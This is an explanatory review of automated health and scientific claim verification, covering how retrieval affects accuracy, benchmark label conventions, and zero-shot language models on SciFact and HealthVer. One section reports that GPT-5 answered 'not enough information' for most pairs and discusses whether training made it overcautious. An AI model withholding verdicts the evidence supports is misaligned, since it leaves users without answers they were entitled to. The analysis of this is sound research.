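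Claims that one thing does not cause or treat another were harder to verify than the positive versions. Annotators could verify 1,001 claims, but for 244 of them they had to change the search terms first. In a sample of 50 such cases, the most common change was replacing informal words such as "Rona" (the coronavirus). Informal language can therefore make evidence harder to find as well as confuse a verifier.

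A failed search doesn't prove that no evidence exists. Annotators had three minutes to refine each search. Among the claims they could not verify, they were confident that evidence existed for about a fifth and that none existed for about a quarter, including the claim that strontium in "chem trails" causes cancer.

Wührl and colleagues also trained RoBERTa to predict from a claim's wording whether annotators would find evidence. They call its F1 of 82 for verifiable claims reliable, but always answering "verifiable" would score about the same, because 69% of the claims are verifiable. For unverifiable claims, its F1 was only 27. The model seemed to rely on how specific the medical terms were. It labeled "fear causes a weakened immune system" unverifiable, though the annotators had found evidence for it.

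## When the system must find its own evidence

Researchers supplied the evidence for most of the models described so far. A deployed fact-checker has to search for it, and the results may be off topic or contradictory, or there may be nothing to find, as with many of the claims in medical tweets. A model trained on gold evidence then receives inputs unlike its training data, even when the claims are familiar.

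Searching can also change the right answer. SciFact's labels record whether one cited abstract supports a claim, refutes it, or does neither (NOINFO). A system that searches all of PubMed may find another paper that settles a NOINFO claim, and the scoring will count its verdict as an error.

### A hundred times more abstracts

In *SciFact-Open*, Wadden, Lo and colleagues (2022) measured the effect of searching a larger collection. They kept 279 claims from SciFact's test set but replaced its roughly 5,000 abstracts with 500,000 from medicine and biology.

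Annotators could not read 500,000 abstracts for every claim, so the researchers used pooling, a method from search-engine evaluation. A search retrieved 50 abstracts per claim, and four verification systems judged them. Annotators then checked the 250 claim-abstract pairs on which each system was most confident, a total of 732 after removing overlaps. About a third of these (251) contained evidence. The researchers counted every unchecked pair as NEI.

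| System | Irrelevant abstracts per relevant one in training | F1, 5,000 abstracts | F1, 500,000 abstracts | Precision, 500,000 | Recall, 500,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VerT5erini | 0 | 68.2 | 36.4 | 25.0 | 67.2 |
| ParagraphJoint | 10 | 69.1 | 50.3 | 54.7 | 46.5 |
| MultiVerS, fewer irrelevant abstracts | 10 | 67.6 | 51.3 | 49.6 | 53.0 |
| MultiVerS | 20 | 72.5 | 52.4 | 73.6 | 40.7 |

The systems' F1 fell by 16 to 32 points when they had to find their own evidence, although the claims were the same. VerT5erini had not trained on irrelevant abstracts, and three quarters of its verdicts were wrong. MultiVerS, which had trained on the most irrelevant abstracts, kept its precision but missed about 60% of the known evidence. The two versions of MultiVerS have the same design, so the difference between them comes from the mix of training data.

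The scores also depend on which systems contributed to the pool, because annotators checked only the pairs those systems had identified. When Wadden and colleagues left out the pairs that VerT5erini had contributed, its F1 fell further, to 30.5.

Searching a larger collection also turns up conflicting evidence. Of the 81 claims with at least two relevant abstracts, 16 had both supporting and refuting evidence. For example, most of the evidence refutes the claim that drinking alcohol reduces cancer risk, but one abstract reports a lower risk of thyroid cancer. Annotators compared the scope of claim and evidence in 206 pairs and found a mismatch in 44%, such as a claim about all medical care paired with a study of gynaecological cancer.

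A system that reads several texts therefore needs a rule for combining its judgments of them, and a poor rule can lead to wrong verdicts. Lakshmi Narayanan, Narenkarthik and Naren Kumar (2026), in *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs*, tested a model trained on MNLI, FEVER and a third inference dataset. It judged five retrieved sentences per claim, one at a time. Their rule ignored the probability of "neutral", so the system answered NEI only when support made up between 48% and 52% of the total for support and contradiction. Half of the test claims were NEI. The system's macro-F1 was 32, and random guessing would score about 30. General language models that read all five sentences together scored 64 to 79. All the contradicted claims came from SciFact and all the NEI claims from a clinical dataset, so a model could also have raised its score by telling the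 two sources apart.

### Nine systems on four datasets

*How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* covers the whole process, from search to verdict, on four datasets:

- **SciFact**, with its collection of about 5,000 abstracts.
- **AVeriTeC**, which has political and social media claims from fact-checking sites, with evidence from the open web.
- **Climate-FEVER**, which pairs climate claims with Wikipedia.
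- **ClimateCheck**, which pairs social media posts about climate with 394,269 scientific abstracts.

The nine systems include a random guesser and four classifiers that see only the claim: two based on word counts and two fine-tuned encoders. The researchers trained these four on each dataset in turn. They gave two Llama 3.1 language models instructions but no task training, and ran them with and without search results. The last two systems, AIC CTU and Sanctuary, find their own evidence and were the winner and runner-up in the 2025 AVeriTeC competition. The table gives macro-F1 for some of the systems.

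| System | Input | AVeriTeC | SciFact | ClimateCheck | Climate-FEVER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | none | 23.3 | 33.2 | 32.8 | 21.8 |
| Word counts (TF-IDF) | claim | 37.1 | 39.6 | 59.5 | 36.8 |
| Longformer | claim | 37.8 | 43.8 | 60.7 | 29.2 |
| Llama 70B | claim | 43.4 | 39.3 | 44.8 | 17.5 |
| Llama 70B | claim and search results | 43.2 | 44.9 | 32.0 | 34.7 |
| AIC CTU | claim and search results | 37.1 | 48.2 | 28.7 | 33.6 |
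| Sanctuary | claim and search results | 48.2 | 70.0 | 31.4 | 38.9 |

Sanctuary was the best system on SciFact, scoring 70.0, but it scored 31.4 on ClimateCheck, slightly below random guessing. Much of the difference comes from its search component, whose top five results included 65% of the relevant abstracts on SciFact but only 12% on ClimateCheck, where the collection is 76 times larger and the posts share few words with the abstracts.

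Better search can recover some of this loss. *ClimateCheck 2026* (Abu Ahmad, Upravitelev et al., 2026) reports the results of a competition on the same kind of task. The winning team trained its search component on ClimateCheck examples, and its top five results included 44% of the relevant abstracts. Its verdicts had a weighted F1 of 74, but this score covered only abstracts that annotators had judged, so verdicts on other abstracts could not lower it.

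### Why a model can do better without evidence

On ClimateCheck, Longformer beat Sanctuary by 29 points without being given any evidence. This is partly because Longformer had trained on ClimateCheck and Sanctuary had not. The wording of claims is also a stronger cue to the label in ClimateCheck, where claim-only models beat random guessing by 27 points, compared with 7 on SciFact.

Repeated claims may also have helped Longformer. The cross-benchmark study lists 3,199 ClimateCheck claims, but Abu Ahmad and colleagues count only 958 distinct ones, even after enlarging the dataset, so the larger number is probably a count of claim-abstract pairs. If the same claim appeared in both the training and test data, Longformer could have memorized its usual label.

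Neither explanation applies to the Llama models, which were not trained on the task. Adding search results lowered the smaller model's accuracy on ClimateCheck by 24 points and the larger one's by 19. Both were prompted to answer NEI if the evidence was insufficient. When a search returns only off-topic abstracts, NEI is the right answer for those abstracts, but it does not match a label that annotators assigned for a different one. Without search results, the model answers from general knowledge, which is often enough for a well-known claim about climate change.

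Replacing the search results with gold evidence raised the Llama models' accuracy by 14 to 22 points, depending on the dataset. The study concludes that search is the main bottleneck. On ClimateCheck, however, gold evidence raised the smaller model's accuracy from 28% to about 42%, still below the 53% it scored from the claim alone. Poor search cannot be the whole explanation there. The model evidently also had trouble using the right abstract.

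The researchers repeated the test with Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model. On 63 AVeriTeC claims, its accuracy was 81% from the claim alone, 38% with search results and 87% with gold evidence. On 55 ClimateCheck claims, the figures were 69%, 60% and 71%, so the model got only one more claim right with gold evidence than from the claim alone. The high claim-only score on AVeriTeC may partly reflect memory, because fact-checkers had published verdicts on those claims before the model was trained. A second search raised its accuracy to 48% on AVeriTeC but did not help on ClimateCheck.

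### The same problem with health claims

Most of these findings concern climate or politics. SciFact is the only biomedical dataset of the four, and its claims were written for the dataset, so the fall from 70 to 31 does not show how a system would perform on health posts.

In *When Retrieval Helps and Distracts*, Deka and Singh (2026) ran a similar comparison on health claims from five datasets: SciFact, HealthVer, PubHealth, HealthFC and PubMedQA. They rewrote each claim as a PubMed query, ranked the results with a second model, and gave the same results to every system. The table shows average macro-F1 on 1,752 test claims.

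| Input | Biomedical encoders | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 54.7 | 33.1 |
| Claim and PubMed results | 38.6 | 34.3 |
| Claim and gold evidence | 69.2 | 64.8 |

The encoders scored 16 points lower with PubMed results than with no evidence. The PubMed results helped on SciFact and PubMedQA, whose claims come from research papers, but often worsened the models' predictions on broader public-health claims. When a claim had a known source paper, the search ranked that paper in its top ten only 22% of the time.

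The encoders' claim-only score probably overstates how well they could judge new claims, because they were trained on PubHealth, whose newswire headlines hint at the label, and more than half of the test claims come from that dataset.

Deka and Singh also propose a measure of how useful the search results are. Let $p_C$, $p_R$ and $p_G$ be the probabilities that a model gives the correct label when it sees the claim alone, the claim with retrieved text, and the claim with gold evidence. The share of the gold evidence's benefit that the search recovers is

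$$\frac{p_R-p_C}{p_G-p_C}$$

Suppose a model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.40 from the claim alone, 0.30 with search results and 0.80 with gold evidence. The result is −0.25, because the search results lowered the probability by 0.10, a quarter of the 0.40 that gold evidence added. The researchers limit each value to between −1 and 1 and average the values over the claims for which gold evidence helps. Because the benefit of searching varied so much by source, they recommend that systems search PubMed selectively.

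### HealthFC: questions from the public

*HealthFC* (Vladika, Schneider and Matthes, 2023) tests models on claims closer to what people ask about their health. Its 750 claims come from Medizin Transparent, a fact-checking site run by the Austrian branch of Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical research. Most checks start from a reader's question, such as "Does melatonin help against jet lag?" The site's team searches research databases for systematic reviews, which combine the results of many studies, and uses individual studies where no review exists. At least two people assess the quality of the studies, and a medical professional checks the article that explains the verdict.

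Vladika and colleagues machine-translated the articles from German and corrected the errors they noticed. They marked up to five sentences in each article that justify its verdict. Of the claims, 202 are labeled supported, 125 refuted and 423 NEI. Supported and refuted claims also have a rating for the strength of the evidence, and most ratings are low.

NEI means something different in HealthFC than in SciFact. A HealthFC claim is NEI if the medical team searched the literature and found no relevant studies, or only poor ones. For example, the claim that the herb cat's claw relieves joint disease is labeled NEI because the trials were too small and varied. A system that found one small positive trial and answered "supported" could be correct under SciFact's rule but wrong under HealthFC's.

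The researchers trained several encoders on HealthFC, and DeBERTa did best. The table gives its macro-F1 with different kinds of evidence. The first row is calculated from the label counts.

| Evidence | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| None: random guessing | 31 |
| None: claim only | 39.3 |
| Text snippets from the top ten Google results | 44.4 |
| Sentences a model selected from the expert article | 65.1 |
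| Gold sentences from the expert article | 81.9 |

Even when the system was given the right article, selecting the sentences automatically lowered the score by 17 points. A single model that learned to select sentences and predict the verdict together reduced this loss to about 14 points. Replacing the article with Google snippets lowered the score by another 21 points, to only five points above the claim-only baseline.

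These figures probably overstate how much performance drops when a system must search for evidence, because the gold sentences come from an article written to answer the exact question being checked. They often state the experts' conclusion, for example that studies cannot confirm a recommendation to take high-dose vitamin C for a cold. Recognising such a conclusion is easier than weighing several trials, and no such article exists when a claim is new.

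### Searching the web or PubMed

Vladika and Matthes (2024), in *Comparing Knowledge Sources for Open-Domain Scientific Claim Verification*, changed only where their system searched for evidence. They found that PubMed worked better for specialised biomedical claims and Wikipedia for everyday health concerns. On HealthFC's 327 supported and refuted claims, the F1 was 76.5 with Wikipedia, 74.5 with Google and 72.0 with PubMed.

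These differences are small, and the scores may be less impressive than they look. If F1 was calculated only for supported claims, as "binary F1" usually means, a system that always answered "supported" would score 76.4. The comparison would then show little about how well the system used any of the three sources.

*Generating Biomedical Fact-Checking Reports with RL-Enhanced Agentic Search* (Wang, Ma and Ni, 2026) compared sources using language models that can search repeatedly, writing each new query after reading earlier results. The comparison used only supported and refuted claims from SciFact and HealthFC. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

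| Search method | GPT-5.2, SciFact | GPT-5.2, HealthFC | Qwen3.5-4B, SciFact | Qwen3.5-4B, HealthFC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.5 | 60.9 | 59.2 | 50.2 |
| PubMed, matching abstracts by meaning | 78.5 | 54.1 | 75.9 | 52.6 |
| PubMed, repeated queries | 78.0 | 71.0 | 81.2 | 70.6 |
| Google, repeated queries | 82.7 | 74.0 | 81.2 | 71.9 |

The way a system searched PubMed mattered more than the choice between PubMed and Google. Matching abstracts by meaning worked well for SciFact's claims but not for HealthFC's, where GPT-5.2 did worse than with no search. Repeated queries raised its HealthFC accuracy by 10 points with PubMed and 13 with Google. Google led in three of the four comparisons, by at most five points, and tied in the other. Google can also return published fact-checks of the same claims, which would give it an advantage it wouldn't have on new claims.

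In the same study, Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B on SciFact by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to earn higher rewards, and tested whether the gains transferred to HealthFC. When they rewarded only correct verdicts, accuracy rose by 9 points on SciFact but only 2 on HealthFC. When they also rewarded well-formed searches and strong evidence, and penalised invented quotations, accuracy rose by 10 points on SciFact and 7 on HealthFC. Training a model to search and quote properly as well therefore seems to transfer better than training it only to reach correct verdicts.

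*Real PMIDs, Wrong Papers* (Saqlain, 2026) tested two small Gemini models on 100 SciFact claims, using the live PubMed database. Searching with the claim itself found the gold paper for only 4 of the 64 supported and refuted claims. When the models wrote their own queries, they found it for about a fifth.

| Evidence | Accuracy, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite (%) | Accuracy, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite (%) |
|---|---|---|
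| None | 55 | 59 |
| PubMed, claim as query | 53 | 49 |
| PubMed, model's own queries | 62 | 62 |
| Gold abstracts | 86 | 79 |

With only 100 claims, the differences among the first three rows could be due to chance. The gap between results with the models' own searches and results with the gold abstracts is too large to be due to chance, and Saqlain concludes that search is the main bottleneck.

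Much of this gap seems to come from how SciFact defines NEI. Gold abstracts raised the number of correct answers by 24 for one model and 17 for the other, and NEI claims accounted for 16 of the increase in each case. On these claims, a model that found a conclusive paper other than the cited one would be marked wrong. When their searches missed the gold paper, the models still gave the right verdict on three quarters of supported and refuted claims. Saqlain acknowledges that some apparent errors may reflect different or newer evidence.

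Search also made the citations much more useful to readers. Without it, the models cited 335 PubMed record numbers. Of these, 327 existed, but a language model used as a judge rated only 3 as relevant to the claim. When the models ran their own searches, about two thirds of their citations were relevant.

### When there is no counter-evidence to find

Better search cannot find evidence that nobody has published. Glockner, Hou and Gurevych (2022), in *Missing Counter-Evidence Renders NLP Fact-Checking Unrealistic for Misinformation*, argue that this is normal for new false claims. A FEVER claim such as "Telemundo is an English-language television network" is easy to refute because Wikipedia describes the network as Spanish-language. They contrast it with a claim that making COVID-19 vaccines could kill half a million sharks. No reliable source would have reported that vaccine production does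 not kill sharks. Fact-checkers refuted the claim by tracing it to a false assumption that the vaccines use squalene, which is harvested from sharks.

Glockner and colleagues examined how the fact-checking sites PolitiFact and Snopes had refuted 100 false claims, and set aside 25 that depended on images, scams or similar problems. For 20 of the remaining 75, the fact-checkers found evidence that contradicted the claim directly. For 49, they had to identify the claim's source and show that it was unreliable or that the claimant had misread it. A system that searches using only the claim's wording cannot do this reliably, because the document that exposes the error may not mention the claim. For example, a text about squalene does not contradict the shark claim, so a model trained on FEVER should answer NEI under that dataset's rule, but fact-checkers call the claim false.

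The researchers also warn that test scores can hide the problem. In MultiFC, whose evidence comes from Google, at least 70% of the false claims came with text that revealed an existing verdict. A BERT model trained on the PolitiFact claims had an F1 of 59 when the evidence revealed the verdict and 26 when it did not. SciFact and COVID-Fact avoid this flaw, but people or machines created their false claims from true ones, so evidence against them always existed.

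Glockner and colleagues limit this argument to claims that PolitiFact and Snopes chose to check. Many health claims say that a treatment works, which researchers can test in a trial. Medizin Transparent's experts used published research to refute 125 of HealthFC's claims. But they judged more than three times as many to be NEI, so counter-evidence was usually missing there too.

HealthVer is another reply, because it pairs false claims from the web with evidence from research papers. Glockner and colleagues rate that evidence as insufficient because it often covers only part of a claim. This is a fair objection to some of HealthVer's SUPPORTS labels, but not to its refutations, which need evidence against only one part of the claim.

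A system can also be useful without refuting a claim. Telling someone that no good study supports a cure may be enough to stop them from relying on it, provided the system has searched well and doesn't present its failure to find evidence as proof that the cure doesn't work. When a claim circulates again after a fact-check, Glockner and colleagues recommend matching it to the published verdict. They object to leaked evidence only when researchers use old claims to predict how a system will handle new ones.

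## Language models never trained on either benchmark

The transfer gap on HealthVer could come from training on the wrong data, or from labels that nobody could predict without seeing examples. Zero-shot prompting, which gives a general language model only instructions, helps separate these causes because it uses no source dataset. GPT-4o and GPT-5 score well on SciFact this way but poorly on HealthVer, so much of the gap remains without any training on a benchmark.

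### A SciFact-trained model compared with GPT-4

Košprdić, Ljajić and colleagues fine-tuned the encoder DeBERTa on SciFact and tested it on 122 held-out pairs in *Scientific Claim Verification with Fine-Tuned NLI Models* (2024). DeBERTa's weighted F1 was 88. With only a short prompt, GPT-4 scored 81, and GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o both scored 79. On HealthVer, DeBERTa scored 44, or 48 after the researchers added the 122 test pairs to its training data.

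They did not test the GPT-4 models on HealthVer. In *VerifAI*, which describes a search engine built around the same verifier, Košprdić, Ljajić and colleagues (2026) wrote that it outperforms GPT-4 on HealthVer, but the benchmark comparison they report uses the 122 SciFact pairs.

The two HealthVer scores convert to macro-F1 scores of about 41 and 47. Both are higher than the 36.62 that Sarrouti and colleagues got from BERT trained on SciFact, but at least 27 points lower than the score of BERT trained on HealthVer.

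Košprdić and colleagues gave their DeBERTa model a title and abstract for every claim, including the NEI ones, and it answered NEI far too often. On HealthVer, its recall was 94% on neutral pairs, 25% on supported pairs and 15% on refuted ones. These figures imply that it answered NEI for about 81% of pairs, when the true share is 40%. Kumar's SciFact-trained models, which had learned from blank evidence fields, made the opposite error, so removing the blanks changed the kind of error but did not close the gap.

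Evidence length may be partly responsible, because the model was trained on whole abstracts and HealthVer's passages are much shorter. Wadden and colleagues' abstract-trained model also often predicted "not enough information" (NEI) when given only selected sentences.

### GPT-4o and GPT-5 on both datasets

Kumar tested GPT-4o and GPT-5 with instructions only, on the same SciFact and HealthVer test data as the fine-tuned models. The table gives F1 for each label. The last row is for the biomedical encoder BioLinkBERT after training on all of HealthVer. Its score for supported claims is calculated from the other figures.

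| Model | Test data | Macro-F1 | Supported | Refuted | NEI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | SciFact | 85.6 | 86.8 | 87.7 | 82.3 |
| GPT-5 | SciFact | 77.9 | 75.1 | 89.1 | 69.5 |
| GPT-4o | HealthVer | 53.2 | 39.7 | 56.8 | 63.1 |
| GPT-5 | HealthVer | 42.4 | 15.9 | 49.4 | 61.9 |
| BioLinkBERT, trained on HealthVer | HealthVer | 81.9 | 82 | 77.4 | 86.3 |

On HealthVer, GPT-4o scored 29 points below the HealthVer-trained encoder and GPT-5 scored 40 points below it. The gap for the FEVER-trained BERT was 37 points, so GPT-5 trailed an in-domain model by about as much as a model trained on Wikipedia claims did.

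Most of the lost performance is on supported pairs. GPT-5 found only 8.8% of them (59 of 671). The published scores and label counts imply that it answered "supported" for about 71 pairs, so it was usually right when it did. They also imply that it answered NEI for about 85% of all pairs. GPT-4o answered NEI for roughly 60% to 75% of pairs and found about a quarter of the supported ones.

Kumar set both models to temperature 0, which makes their answers as repeatable as possible, and to minimal reasoning, and did not ask them to work through the evidence step by step. These settings severely restrict GPT-5, which OpenAI designed to reason before answering. The prompt also did not explain HealthVer's labelling rules, and the scoring treated any unrecognised answer as NEI, which may have added a few NEI answers. The results therefore show how the models perform when they answer quickly from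 a brief instruction, not the best score GPT-5 could reach.

### Overcautious models or unexpected labels

The models may score low partly because they answer NEI when the evidence is good enough for a verdict. GPT-5 did this on SciFact too. It found 95.5% of the NEI claims, but its NEI F1 of 69.5 implies that only about 55% of its NEI answers were correct. SciFact's annotators required the evidence to imply the whole claim, so HealthVer's looser rule can't explain those mistakes. Kumar suspects that training on human feedback made GPT-5 too cautious, but the experiment does not test this.

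Some of GPT-5's caution on SciFact may have been warranted, because the marked sentences Kumar supplied do not always justify the label without the rest of the abstract.

Another explanation is that HealthVer's labels follow conventions a careful reader would not guess. HealthVer counts partial support as support, but instructions written for language models often do not. *LLMpedia* (2026), a study of encyclopedia articles written by a language model, tells its verifier to answer "insufficient" when the evidence addresses a claim only partially. The medical verification prompt in *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (2026) allows "supports" only if a passage states or entails the complete claim. A model that followed either instruction would lose points on HealthVer for claims with only partial support, even though it had answered as instructed.

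However, the rule on partial support can't account for most of the missing answers. It probably affects 100 to 300 of the supported test pairs, by the rough estimate given earlier for claims that state several facts. GPT-5 missed 612 supported pairs, so even if it missed every partly supported pair, at least half of its misses would have another cause. GPT-5 also scored 11 points lower than GPT-4o against the same labels, so some of its loss must come from the model or its settings.

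HealthVer's labels are also too consistent to be mostly noise. The annotators' kappa of 0.76 corresponds to agreement on about 84% of pairs, and BioLinkBERT's score of 81.9 after training on HealthVer is close to that. Some evidence passages appear in both the training and test data, which raises the score, but a model could not reach it if the labels were arbitrary. If conventions are the problem, annotators applied them fairly steadily and a model can learn them from examples.

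### Med-V1: training on machine-written claims

A different prompt and a review of disputed answers give more direct evidence about the labels. In *Med-V1*, Jin, Fang and colleagues (2026) trained two small, three-billion-parameter language models to judge how far a research abstract supports a claim. The training data contains no examples from SciFact or HealthVer.

For that data, GPT-4o-mini wrote two claims for each of a million PubMed articles, one that the article should support and one that it should refute. The instructions for refuted claims discouraged simple negations with "not". A search model then found the ten most similar articles for each claim, so the evidence was often on the right subject but neither supported nor refuted the claim.

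GPT-4o-mini scored each pair on a five-point scale:

- −2 for strong contradiction
- −1 for partial contradiction
- 0 for neutral or unrelated
- +1 for partial agreement
- +2 for strong agreement

When a claim's articles received a mix of supporting, contradicting and neutral scores, two stronger models, Llama-3.3-70B and o3-mini, also scored the pairs. Jin and colleagues kept a pair if two of the three models gave it the same score and the third was within one point. This left about 1.5 million pairs, 36% of them neutral. The team fine-tuned the small models on these scores and the accompanying explanations, then used reinforcement learning with a higher reward for scores closer to the label.

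The test covered five biomedical datasets. Two were the whole-abstract versions of SciFact and HealthVer that Wadden and colleagues had prepared. The other three were MedAESQA, which is for checking whether citations in model-written medical answers support the text, and two sets of yes-or-no questions turned into claims. Both kinds of agreement counted as "supported" and both kinds of contradiction as "refuted".

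| Model | Average accuracy on the five datasets (%) |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, before training | 51.1 |
| Med-V1 based on Llama | 72.8 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, before training | 51.5 |
| Med-V1 based on Qwen | 73.2 |
| Larger models, including GPT-4o and GPT-5 | 71.7 to 73.6 |

On MedAESQA, the two Med-V1 models scored 74.8% and 73.3%, and GPT-5 scored 70.3%. Med-V1's accuracy was lower on some datasets, including HealthVer. Still, it outperformed the untrained models on all five datasets, by 27% to 71% in relative terms, so training on machine-written claims did help with the naturally occurring claims in HealthVer. The neutral training pairs may be part of the reason, since they contain real, related text, as Qiu and colleagues recommend for NEI examples.

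GPT-4o and GPT-5 scored within two points of each other on average in this test, but 8 to 11 points apart in Kumar's. The Med-V1 prompt defines each rating on the scale and asks for a detailed explanation before the score. This suggests Kumar's brief instructions and minimal reasoning caused much of GPT-5's extra caution, although the two models could still differ on HealthVer, since the average covers five datasets.

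### Checking the disputed answers

Jin and colleagues then sampled 20 errors from each dataset for each Med-V1 model. Two annotators reviewed every case independently and settled disagreements by discussion. They separated genuine model errors from cases where the claim was faulty or the model's answer was also acceptable.

| Dataset | Errors reviewed | Model's answer also acceptable | Faulty claim | Genuine model error |
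|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthVer | 40 | 22 | 8 | 10 |
| SciFact | 40 | 21 | 0 | 19 |
| MedAESQA | 40 | 31 | 2 | 7 |

By this count, three quarters of the HealthVer errors were not clear failures of the model, compared with about half on SciFact. If a model got 65% of HealthVer right and three quarters of its errors were also not clear failures, the reviewers would accept about 91% of its answers.

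That is probably too generous. The reviewers read the model's explanation along with the claim and the abstract, and the explanation may have persuaded them to accept doubtful answers. They also checked only the answers that disagreed with the label, so they would have missed cases where the model and the label were both wrong. The result can't be applied to GPT-5 in Kumar's test either, because GPT-5's errors there were mostly excess NEI answers and Med-V1's may be of other kinds.

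One of the faulty claims is that "a popular treatment to tamp down the immune system" may help a few severely ill patients but could harm many others. A reader of the original article would know which treatment this was, but an annotator with only the sentence and an abstract has to guess. Another claim, that software exists for automated analysis of FISH images, which show where particular genes lie on chromosomes, is wrongly labelled as supported. The abstract describes how to create such images but does not discuss software for analysing them.

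In one MedAESQA example, the claim lists four treatments that reduce symptoms of post-traumatic stress disorder, but the abstract covers only two. Med-V1 answered "partial agreement", which counts as "supported", while MedAESQA's label is neutral. HealthVer would label the same pair as supported. A model that treats all partly supported claims the same way will therefore lose points on one of these datasets, however well it reads the evidence.

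The Med-V1 prompt also conflicts with HealthVer because it instructs the model to give a score of 0 if the article studies different subjects from those in the claim. A model that followed this instruction would answer NEI to HealthVer's claim about surgical masks, which the annotators labeled refuted based on hamster experiments.

Of these studies, this review comes closest to re-annotating HealthVer. It supports the explanation that labelling conventions contribute to the gap, but doesn't measure how much, because nobody relabelled a random sample of the whole test set.

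### Other datasets and newer models

Language models don't overuse NEI on every dataset. In *OpenFC*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash on HealthFC and found that they answered NEI too rarely. The models had to search for their own evidence, and a model that accepts a weak study at face value will give a verdict where HealthFC's experts chose NEI. The models' use of NEI thus depends on the task and on what the label means there, so general caution can't explain both results.

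Lakshmi Narayanan and colleagues also found that language models can use NEI well. Three open models, given only instructions, correctly labelled 70% to 78% of SciFact's claims and 79% to 84% of the claims in CliniFact, a clinical dataset. Always answering NEI would score about 65% on CliniFact. However, CliniFact has no refuted claims, and a model that leans towards NEI has an advantage there.

Stronger models may also be too quick to call claims false. *MedSNIP* (Iqbal, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which verifiers with stronger reasoning wrongly marked correct medical text as false. *MedSNIP*'s own test on HealthFC can't show whether newer models overuse the "not enough information" (NEI) label, because it excluded the dataset's 423 NEI claims from scoring.

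The newest model in these tests is Claude Fable 5, which scored an F1 of 86.3 in *SciTrue* (2026), ahead of GPT-5.5 at 84.5. The test used scientific claims with tables and figures as evidence, so the scores are a poor guide to how well either model would check health claims from the web. On HealthVer, the newest model with published results here is GPT-5.

### No gap on HealthFC

In *Combining Evidence and Reasoning for Biomedical Fact-Checking*, Barone, Romano and colleagues (2025) tested a system called CER under the same conditions on SciFact, whose claims were written for the dataset, and HealthFC, whose claims were collected from real-world sources. CER searches PubMed for evidence, has the language model Mixtral write a justification, and passes the claim, evidence and justification to a classifier. With a DeBERTa classifier that had no training on the target dataset, CER had a macro-F1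 of 53.7 on SciFact and 54.6 on HealthFC. GPT-4o mini scored 38.3 and 39.1.

Neither system did worse on the public's questions than on claims from research papers. This suggests that real-world claims are not always harder for a model without benchmark training, and that something more specific to HealthVer lowers scores there. But both systems scored poorly on both datasets, and CER had to find its own evidence, so its search may have limited the scores more than the claims did. Training the DeBERTa classifier on the target dataset raised its score by 7 points on SciFact and 13 on HealthFC.

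Barone and colleagues also trained CER on one dataset and tested it on another, after removing the NEI claims. CER transferred better from BioASQ-7b, a set of 745 yes-or-no biomedical questions, to SciFact and HealthFC than from either of those to BioASQ-7b. They attribute this to BioASQ-7b's greater variety. The label mix could also have contributed, because 82% of the claims in BioASQ-7b are true, and removing NEI takes away the label on which performance usually drops most when models are transferred.

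### Have the models seen the test data?

SciFact has been public since 2020 and HealthVer since 2021. GPT-4o and GPT-5 are newer than both, so the models' training data may include the claims together with their labels. Kumar tested on SciFact's development set, and Košprdić and colleagues drew their 122 pairs from its training and development sets, all of which have public labels. A model that had memorized those labels would score too high, and its score would no longer measure how well it reads evidence.

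Both models did badly on HealthVer, so there is little sign that they had memorised it. Memorised labels could still have raised GPT-4o's score on SciFact, which would exaggerate the difference between the two datasets. GPT-5 is newer but scored lower than GPT-4o on SciFact, which makes a large effect from memorised labels less likely, though GPT-5's settings may have hidden one.

Jin and colleagues checked whether the test sets shared any articles or identical claims with Med-V1's training data. They found similar accuracy on the test examples whose articles did not overlap. The check did not cover the text that the original Llama and Qwen models were trained on, or the training data of the models that labelled the pairs.

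Prior knowledge of the subject is harder to rule out than memorized labels. A model whose training data included other sources saying that garlic does not cure COVID-19 can reject that claim without using the passage supplied with it. Testing on claims and studies published after a model's training ended would reduce both problems, but HealthVer's questions about the first year of the pandemic are now too old for that.
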